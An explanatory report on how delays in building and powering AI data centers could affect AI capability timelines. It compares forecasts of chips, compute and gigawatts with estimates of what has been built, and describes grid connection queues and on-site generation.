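# Physical infrastructure delays and AI capability timelines

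## What AI data centers provide and how a late one could slow AI

An AI data center is an industrial site that houses, powers and cools the specialized chips on which companies build and run AI models. The largest use as much electricity as a city. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, ranked a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first among the operating sites it tracks. Amazon supplies the campus to the AI developer Anthropic. The computing equipment there can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while San Diego draws about 800 on average.

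AI data centers supply what the industry calls compute. The word means both the capacity of chips, measured in operations per second, and the total number of operations a task uses. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability usually assume that compute keeps growing fast. That growth requires new data centers, and some open late. A site can have its walls up and its chips on order but still be waiting for a grid connection. Whether such a delay also makes AI reach that level later depends on what developers would have done with the missing compute.

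### What developers do with compute

A training run produces a model. Chips pass enormous quantities of text, code and images through a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and change the numbers slightly after each batch so that the network predicts better. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Before a full run, researchers also use compute to test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that are never released. Serving users, which engineers call inference, takes compute too, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more than a model giving a one-line reply.

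Final training runs, which produce named models, take a smaller share of research and development compute spending than people tend to assume. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 and 22.6 percent for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

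AI companies split their compute differently between research and serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for each, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

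AI capability has risen alongside compute, and compute is very likely part of the cause. Larger networks trained on more data make fewer errors, and the improvement has been regular enough for developers to plan around it. Developers also use compute to run experiments that turn up better training methods. A trained model does better on hard problems when it can use more compute on them, for instance by reasoning at length. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year.

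A common measure of the resulting capability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. It reflects how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on it. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The best models have since become too capable for the test to measure well, and since May 2026 METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

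Algorithms and data improved over the same years, so the trend alone does not show how much of the rise came from compute. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess that better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data supplying the rest. Even if that guess is right, compute would still be important, because the experiments that lead to better algorithms run on the same chips.

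### The parts of a site, and how to measure one

The AI chips sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, and the servers stand in racks inside a large, plain building. Nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, so cooling units with big fans surround the building or cover its roof. A substation lowers high-voltage power from the grid to a voltage the site can use, and diesel generators provide backup if the supply fails. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts recognize AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling units, generators and substations.

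The electricity comes from the public grid or from generation at the site, called on-site or behind-the-meter power. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, relies on natural gas turbines. The developer placed them just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A site that starts on its own power will almost always connect to the grid eventually.

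A data center can operate only when its power, cooling and chips are all in place. Neither chips stored in a warehouse nor a finished hall without a substation adds usable computing capacity.

A data center's electrical size may be given as IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware alone, or as facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. To estimate facility power from IT power, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. At the higher multiplier, Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts of IT power, would need about 1,320 megawatts of facility power. An unlabeled figure in gigawatts (thousands of megawatts) is therefore ambiguous by up to 40 percent.

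Much of a data center's electricity never reaches an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that in a typical site with Nvidia's GB200 servers, each watt at the chip requires another 0.53 watts for the rest of the server. Network switches and other equipment outside the servers raise that total by 14 percent, and cooling and losses raise it by a further 40 percent. The site therefore needs 2.44 watts for every watt at the chip (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4). These figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

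Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs roughly $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to the facility, land and utility works. A missing piece of comparatively cheap electrical equipment can leave the servers and networks idle.

Power is an imperfect guide to computing capacity, since newer chips do more with each watt. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022: 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that most of the largest training runs probably use. Epoch AI credits Colossus 2 with about 1.11 million of these units, which gives

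946,000 kilowatts ÷ 1,112,000 H100-equivalents ≈ 0.85 kilowatts each.

A real H100 needs more than that, about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Colossus 2 uses less power per H100-equivalent because it holds roughly 440,000 newer chips. One of the types installed there, the GB200, takes 2.09 kilowatts but matches 2.53 H100s. The same site could run only about 650,000 H100s. The power figure is an estimate, and Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

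From here it is a short step to the amount of training such a site could do. Its peak rate is 1,112,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵, or about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. No run sustains the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak performance that goes into useful work is the utilization, and at an assumed 30 percent the total is

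2.2 × 10²¹ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.30 ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁷ operations.

The total is proportional to the assumed percentage. Denain and Wu used 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training, which would give between 2.9 × 10²⁷ and 6.7 × 10²⁷. They assumed lower values for reinforcement learning, and at 10 percent the total falls to 1.9 × 10²⁷. A single run is unlikely to get the whole site, because Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-tool company Cursor share it. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

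### From a late building to a late capability

The argument that construction delays hold AI back has four steps: a site opens late, a developer has less compute than it planned for, training runs or experiments start later, and a capability arrives later than it otherwise would have. The delay can shrink or disappear between any two steps.

A data center is late only relative to an expected date, so a forecaster who already assumed that builders miss their announced dates would count the delay twice by adding it again. Large sites also open in stages, so news that a campus is behind schedule may concern only its last building. Colossus 2, for example, ran for months at about a quarter of its present capacity.

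A late data center need not leave its intended user short of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, and Epoch AI judges that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A developer with money can bid for some of the rest. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Whatever the reason for the purchase, it shows that developers can get very large amounts of compute at short notice, though at a higher price. Anthropic told investors that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year contracts, and named it as a main cause of the quarter's operating loss.

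But renting has limits. Anthropic's suppliers include its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Spare capacity may also be getting scarcer. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. In a general shortage, one developer can fill its gap only by taking compute from someone else, so total compute stays just as far behind plan.

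A developer that ends up short of compute can still choose what to delay. If half its compute serves users and a tenth of the other half goes to final training runs, roughly the proportions at OpenAI, those runs use about 5 percent of the total. A developer that loses a fifth of its expected compute could therefore protect them completely by cutting elsewhere. It would then run fewer experiments, which would slow progress in algorithms, or turn away customers whose payments would have helped finance the next site. Protecting a run is harder when it needs more closely connected chips than any open site can offer.

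Delaying a training run also does not necessarily delay a capability by the same amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, although the total for developing it, including experiments, was probably higher. Competition further weakens the link between one developer's delay and the date when any AI first reaches a given level. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million and Anthropic at 1.2 million, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Among developers so closely matched, a setback for one may change who reaches that level first more than it changes the date, but rivals cannot make up for a shortage that affects all of them.

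### Slips, slowdowns and takeoff

How much a delay matters in the long run depends on whether compute growth recovers. In a slip, a site opens some months late and growth then continues as before. A slowdown is a lasting fall in the yearly growth rate of compute.

Computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, according to the latest figure in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, if every site slips by six months, every level of compute arrives six months late, whether it was due in two years or in ten, and compute at any later date is lower by a factor of about 1.6. If growth instead falls to twofold a year, the delay increases for as long as the slower rate lasts. It is four and a half months for the level of compute due after one year, nine months for the level due after two years, and a year and a half for the level due after four.

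Reports about individual sites rarely show whether growth is slowing or only running a fixed time behind schedule, because sites open late in both cases. Delays slow growth only if they keep getting longer. If every site is six months late, year after year, growth continues at its old rate. If the delay lengthens by three months for each year of planned growth, four years of planned building takes five, and growth drops from 2.6-fold a year to about 2.1-fold.

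The distinction between a slip and a slowdown also matters for takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. A slip that ends before takeoff begins postpones takeoff without making it longer. A slowdown that lasts into takeoff could make it longer. How much longer depends on how far AI-made improvements in algorithms can substitute for new hardware.

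## What forecasts require in chips and power, and what has been built

A delayed data center can make a forecast wrong only if the forecast depends on its compute, and forecasters do not always state how much compute they assume. For example, someone who extends METR's time-horizon trend to 2028 gives a capability and a date but no compute figure. That trend formed while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, so anyone who extends it is implicitly assuming that roughly similar growth will continue.

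### From a capability to chips and gigawatts

Some forecasters state a requirement, often in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 10²⁷. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this measure. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its original model used time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

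Converting effective compute into hardware requires first removing the gains expected from better algorithms. Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times the effective compute that went into Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms supply 60 to 80 percent of the four factors of ten in that increase, in line with the rough guess in *My picture of the present in AI*, physical compute has to supply the remaining 0.8 to 1.6 factors of ten. The training run must then be 6 to 40 times as large as Grok 4's, or between 3.2 × 10²⁷ and 2.0 × 10²⁸ operations.

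The next step is to divide by what one chip can do. Over 100 days at 30 percent utilization, one H100-equivalent performs

1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.1 × 10²¹ operations,

so the run needs between 0.6 and 3.9 million H100-equivalents. If each takes 0.85 kilowatts of IT power, as at Colossus 2, and cooling and losses add 40 percent, the facility power comes to between 0.7 and 4.6 gigawatts.

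That covers only the final run. If final runs use about 5 percent of a developer's compute over a year, roughly the proportion at OpenAI, the developer needs between 3.4 and 21 million H100-equivalents in total. Chip companies had sold about 31 million worldwide by the middle of 2026, according to an estimate explained below. The milestone could therefore require anywhere from a ninth to two-thirds of those chips, and that whole range comes from uncertainty about algorithms. A 10 percent shortfall in compute is small by comparison.

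### What the forecasters assumed

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected the largest training cluster, the group of chips used for a single run, to grow tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. He assumed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, so his power figures rise at the same rate as his chip figures and don't account for chips becoming more efficient.

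Two months later Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which was more about what was possible than what was likely. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the paper examined whether power, chips, data or the time signals take to travel between chips would stop that growth. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip supply the tightest limits. According to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, Epoch AI re-examined the bottlenecks in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, and found that each could probably be overcome.

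In 2025, RAND, a US research institute, projected that the world's AI data centers would need 68 gigawatts of power by 2027 and up to 327 by 2030. It assumed that chip supply and training compute would keep growing exponentially. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives these figures.

Dean's (2025) *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027* is the most detailed of the four. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He got that rate by multiplying the expected annual growth in computing per unit of chip area (1.35-fold) by the expected annual growth in chip area produced (1.65-fold).

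The second rate depends on advanced packaging, which joins an AI chip's processor closely to its memory, and on the supply of a fast kind of memory called high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected suppliers to double their production capacity for each every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. He did not expect the supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to be a limit before 2028. AI used at most 3 percent of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, in 2023. He expected wafer supply to slow the growth in chip area to a factor of about 1.25 a year after 2027.

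| Forecast | What the figures measure | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | Largest training cluster | – | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | – | 10 million, 10 GW | 100 million, 100 GW |
| Epoch AI (August 2024) | Largest feasible training run | – | – | – | – | 2 × 10²⁹ operations |
| RAND (2025) | Power for all AI data centers | 21 GW | – | 68 GW | – | up to 327 GW |
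| Dean (April 2025) | All AI chips, and power for them | 18 million, 15 GW | 40 million, 29 GW | 100 million, 62 GW | – | – |

In their world totals, RAND and Dean both calculate power from the number of chips. Neither reduces the number of running chips to account for shortages of power or finished buildings. This affects what it means to say that the world is "on pace" with these totals.

### Chips sold and chips running

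Estimates of the world total rely mostly on chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks five large chip designers through their accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online, and does not subtract retired chips. Most of its estimates have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so a gap of 10 or 20 percent between a forecast and an estimate is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

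Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived soon after ChatGPT, the rate was about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. Meanwhile, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s, as much as Dean thought the whole world had produced in 2023.

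Dean forecast that annual production would grow 2.2- to 2.4-fold each year, from 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024 to 60 million in 2027. Sales have grown slightly faster than he expected.

Estimates of the total stock of AI chips have risen with each publication. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put it at 17.1 million. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated about 20 million for the end of 2025. Fuller sales data for late 2025 probably account for part of the increase.

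The stock tripled during 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI's average since 2022 is higher, at 3.3-fold a year, but the gap does not by itself show that construction problems are slowing growth, because the average includes the boom of 2023. If yearly additions grow 2.5-fold each year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, even if every building opens on time.

Epoch AI's figures imply that chip companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. Multiplying by 2.6 gives about 31 million by mid-2026. Dean's totals for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026 imply about 27 million by mid-2026, assuming steady growth between them. The table compares these two estimates and shows how many H100-equivalents would be running if chips take three or six months to go from sale to use.

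| Millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast | 18 | 27 |
| Chips sold | 20 | 31 |
| Chips running, if installation takes three months | 16 | 25 |
| Chips running, if installation takes six months | 12 | 20 |

Chips sold are the fairest comparison, because Dean calculated his stock by adding up production. On that measure, the world was about two months ahead of his forecast in mid-2026, or roughly on pace. Reaching 100 million by the end of 2027 would take growth of about 2.2-fold a year from then on, so the forecast would still come true if growth slowed to that rate from 2.6-fold.

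AI developers can use only the chips that are running, however, and the delay between Nvidia selling a chip and that chip starting work has not been measured well. Operational capacity in mid-2026 was about a month behind Dean's path if the delay is three months, and more than four months behind if it is six. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by the end of that year it reported only weeks. CoreWeave may not be representative of the industry, since hardware delivered to a hall without power can't run until the power arrives. Nvidia may also book a sale before the cloud company receives anything, because it often sells to server makers first.

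So compute could well be on pace by the usual count while a growing number of chips sit idle. Data center delays would reduce chip sales only once buyers began to cut their orders. A direct count of operating sites would show whether this is happening, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute.

### How the forecasters graded themselves

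The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, though compute growth was mostly on schedule. Scores on a benchmark of programming tasks rose less than expected, OpenAI's valuation fell short of the forecast, and AI sped up software research less than the scenario predicted. A general lack of chips therefore probably did not cause the slower progress.

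The size of the largest training run was the possible exception on compute. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model much larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it stressed that it was extremely uncertain. A lack of large sites seems unlikely to be the reason, since the largest site's computing capacity more than doubled between February and the end of 2025. Developers more likely found better uses for the chips.

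*AI 2027* depends more on the leading company's compute than on the world total. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, because the company would take a larger share of a growing stock. He estimated that OpenAI had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which would grow to 1.6 million by the end of 2025 at his rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million by then.

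OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep growing indefinitely by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Together they probably had 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20 percent and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's total, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, even if every data center opens on time, their growth will have to slow to the world's rate unless total production speeds up. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

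The AI Futures Project's dates already account for a slowdown. *AI 2027* has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, this would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group moved the start back about half a year, to mid-2028, and the end back about a year, to mid-2030, because it expects training compute and human research staff to grow more slowly.

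Other forecasters have lowered their estimates for chips in particular. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected 435 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on newer, unpublished work by the same group, forecasts about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with yearly growth falling from around 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold. The main reason is a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. If that is right, chip-making will slow the growth of compute even if builders and utilities keep up. A forecaster who added a separate allowance for late data centers could then be counting some of the same slowdown twice, because a late data center doesn't hold up chips that haven't been made.

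### The largest single sites

Aschenbrenner's forecast is best compared with the record for the largest single site. He expected a cluster of about a million H100-equivalents and one gigawatt around 2026. Colossus 2 reached about 1.1 million in mid-2026, with 946 megawatts of IT power. He was also right about the speed by this measure. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.2-fold he forecast. His wider forecast has had mixed results so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his predictions and found three on track and one clearly wrong, his prediction that open-source models would fade. The other four were still open or too early to grade.

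Several companies share Colossus 2, so its million H100-equivalents are not quite the same as a training cluster of that size. The site is as large as Aschenbrenner forecast, but it may not have hosted a training run of the size he predicted.

The record for power has grown more slowly, and Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year. Both records are growing faster than before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that between 2019 and early 2025, the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months and their power needs doubled every year. The newer rates are based on about ten data points over two years, so the next few openings could change them considerably.

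The site with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. Anthropic and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2, but Amazon's own chips there supply only about 820,000 H100-equivalents.

Computing records are a poor test of whether builders finish on time. Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record at some point since August 2024. When one of them is late, another may set the next record instead, leaving the trend almost unchanged. The trend would show a general slowdown, but it might not show months of delay at individual sites.

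Plans for the next two years fall below the trend. If computing capacity at the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million. The gap is wider in power, where the trend leads to about 4.7 gigawatts by May 2028 and the largest planned site has 2.3. If every site on the list opens on schedule, the record for computing capacity will double about every ten months and the record for power about every eighteen.

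Some of this gap will close as developers announce new sites and expand old ones, since analysts can list only the plans they can see. But large sites take years to build, so little time is left to add one for early 2028. Aschenbrenner's next step, 10 million H100-equivalents in about 2028, would arrive around May 2028 if the trend continues, or in spring 2029 at the slower pace of the listed plans. A developer could get there sooner by linking several sites for one training run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects AI companies to do this if single sites cannot get enough power.

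Epoch AI's run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations looks easier to reach by its date, the end of 2030. At 30 percent utilization, it would need 39 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, but only 13 million for 300 days. Even at the pace of the listed plans, one site could have 13 million by the summer of 2029, and a 300-day run would finish around the middle of 2030, about half a year early. This schedule would require one developer to have the whole of the world's largest site for ten months.

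### Whether efficient chips have hidden a shortage of power

If chips had become more efficient than forecasters expected, the world could have the computing capacity they predicted with fewer gigawatts of power than forecast. A count in H100-equivalents would then hide the difficulty of getting electricity.

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. That exceeds the 2025 forecasts from both RAND (21 gigawatts) and Dean (15 gigawatts). Dean did not expect the total to reach 29 gigawatts until the end of 2026.

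Thirty gigawatts for 20 million H100-equivalents works out to 1.5 kilowatts each, compared with about 0.8 in Dean's forecast for the same date. Older chips account for some of the difference. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is rated at 1.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the chip alone, compared with 0.7 for the H100 and 0.41 for a Google chip from 2024. But even Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 1.2 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent at the 1.4 multiplier, whereas Dean had assumed 0.75 for 2025.

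Different accounting may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's maximum rated power by 2.5, based on a site with GB200 servers. With the big cloud companies' lower overheads, the total would be nearer 26 gigawatts. Average consumption is also only 60 to 80 percent of capacity. If only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, they consumed perhaps 14 to 19 gigawatts, which is close to Dean's 15.

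His figure may therefore have been about right as an estimate of electricity consumed, but builders have to provide for the maximum draw. The chips alone are rated at a combined total of about 12 gigawatts, so 15 gigawatts would have left only 3 for everything else on the sites.

Computing capacity at the largest sites has grown 3.3-fold a year while power has grown 2.3-fold, because better chips have increased the computing per watt by about 1.4 times a year. If that continued, a cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents in mid-2028 would need about 6 gigawatts, rather than the 10 Aschenbrenner allowed. The power built could then fall well short of his forecast even if computing capacity matched it.

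Even with more efficient chips, AI developers would still need much more electricity. Suppose the stock reaches Dean's 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. The first 20 million need about 30 gigawatts. The other 80 million need another 93 if they are as efficient as the GB200, or 62 if they use a third less power than that for the same computing capacity. The total is about 90 to 125 gigawatts, compared with Dean's 62 and RAND's 68. This is in line with the recent trend, since Ostrovsky reports that data centers' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year, and two doublings from 30 gigawatts make 120. To run the chips in *AI 2027*, developers would need 60 to 95 gigawatts of new capacity in the two years from the end of 2025, compared with 47 in Dean's forecast.

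## Getting electricity to a site

Developers can get their share of those 60 to 95 gigawatts from the public grid, from on-site generation, or from both. The grid is usually cheaper and more reliable once a site is connected, but the wait for a connection can last most of a decade. On-site power can come sooner, but the developer has to buy, fuel and run the equivalent of a power station.

Most developers still prefer the grid. Latitude Media (2026) reported that, of 140 large data centers due to open in 2026 and tracked by the research firm Sightline Climate, more than half planned to connect to the grid. Only 3 percent planned to rely entirely on on-site power, and a quarter had not disclosed a power source. Some of the best-known projects, including OpenAI's Stargate sites and Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, plan to use both grid and on-site power.

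### How a site connects to the grid

The developer first applies to the local utility, stating how much power the site will need and how quickly its demand will rise as each building opens. A large site also affects power lines well beyond the utility's area, so the regional grid operator gets involved. PJM, the largest US operator, runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its area includes Northern Virginia, where data centers are most concentrated. In PJM, the utility typically requests transmission service on the data center's behalf, under rules laid out in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission of electricity between states.

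Engineers then simulate the grid with the new site attached. They look at the hours of highest demand and at what would happen if a major line or transformer failed. If any lines would overload or the voltage would fall too far, they list the network upgrades that would prevent it, such as new lines or an extra substation.

AI data centers need closer study than most customers because their power consumption can change very fast. SPP, which runs the grid in a band of central states from North Dakota to northern Texas, requires up to three additional studies for large sites, with fees and deposits of up to $335,000. It also generally limits changes in a site's consumption to 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full power, but a training run can stop or restart within seconds. The site would probably need batteries to keep its draw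 from the grid within the limit.

If the developer accepts the results, it signs an agreement that settles who pays for the upgrades and how much power the site may draw at each stage. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that utilities increasingly want money in advance, because a data center that never opens would leave them with equipment nobody needs.

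The last step is to build the upgrades, which probably takes most of the time. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia has grown from two years to as much as seven. PJM expects its own studies to take about two years and wants to reduce that to one, which would shorten a seven-year wait to six.

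The demand can also be very large relative to the local network. AES Ohio, a utility in PJM's area, forecasts 6.3 gigawatts of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak. The existing lines could not carry that much power, even with procedural changes.

New sites need power plants as well as lines. PJM holds auctions in which generators commit to being available in a future year. FERC (2026) noted in a separate order that the auction for 2027/28 fell 6.6 gigawatts short of what PJM considers necessary for reliability. Osmonbekov reports that US power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. That figure covers power plants, not data centers, but a data center may have to wait for new plants as well as for its own connection.

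### Why the queues are so long

In April 2026 ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users. The highest demand Texas has ever recorded is about 85 gigawatts. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) attributes more than 87 percent of the requests to data centers and classifies 311 gigawatts as phantom demand. Its figures leave roughly 46 gigawatts of data center requests that could be real, which is about a ninth of the queue but more than half of the state's record peak.

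Phantom requests accumulate because filing one costs little. Developers often pursue several locations at once to see which gets permits and power first, so a single planned data center can appear in several queues. Landowners and new developers also announce projects before they have financing or equipment orders. A good place in the queue is itself valuable, since some businesses now sell or lease land that has a grid connection or will soon have one.

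Serious developers wait longer because engineers also have to study requests for projects that will never be built, and because a withdrawal can change which upgrades everyone else needs. Ohio's biggest utility was so overwhelmed by requests that it temporarily stopped accepting new ones.

PJM has a different version of the problem because it has no queue for large users. Instead, utilities report the large loads they expect, and PJM reviews those reports every year (PJM, 2026). Its latest guidelines give more weight to how likely each project is to go ahead. The forecasts can change a lot. PJM had planned to buy about 6,800 megawatts of extra generating capacity to cover a shortfall in 2028/29. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement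 plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

The proportions make this look like stronger evidence of phantom demand than it is. The shortfall is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in the forecast can remove most of it. The 6.2 gigawatts that disappeared equal about a fifth of the 30 gigawatts of data center growth PJM had forecast for 2024 to 2030. Some utilities may also have lowered their forecasts because real projects were running late.

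### Generating power on site

Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient large gas plants, burn gas in one turbine and use its exhaust heat to make steam for another. Cleanview reports lead times of up to seven years for them, so a developer that orders one today may wait as long as it would for a slow grid connection. The three main manufacturers suffered when a boom in gas plants collapsed in the early 2000s, and they don't plan to expand production much.

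Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, instead bought aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines. They are smaller and quicker to install than a combined-cycle plant but need more fuel for the same electricity. Crusoe ordered 29 of about 35 megawatts each, enough for roughly a gigawatt. Other developers did the same, and lead times soon rose for these turbines too. One application for a Stargate site in New Mexico listed 34 turbines of two models, with the mix "depending on availability for purchase". By then, turbine lead times had reached several years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

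Reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck or ship engines, are another option. Vantage Data Centers ordered more than 670 of them, each producing a little under 4 megawatts, to supply 2.58 gigawatts at a Texas site. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius and its partner arranged to buy 400 megawatts of engines but have struggled to get an air permit.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they produce much less of the pollution that air permits restrict. In April 2026 the New Mexico developers withdrew their turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy. They plan 2.45 gigawatts, about 2,400 times as much as an office-park installation that Bloom features on its website. In July 2025 Bloom promised to power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days, but an order of this size will be much harder to deliver. The fuel cells also cannot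 start until a gas pipeline reaches the site.

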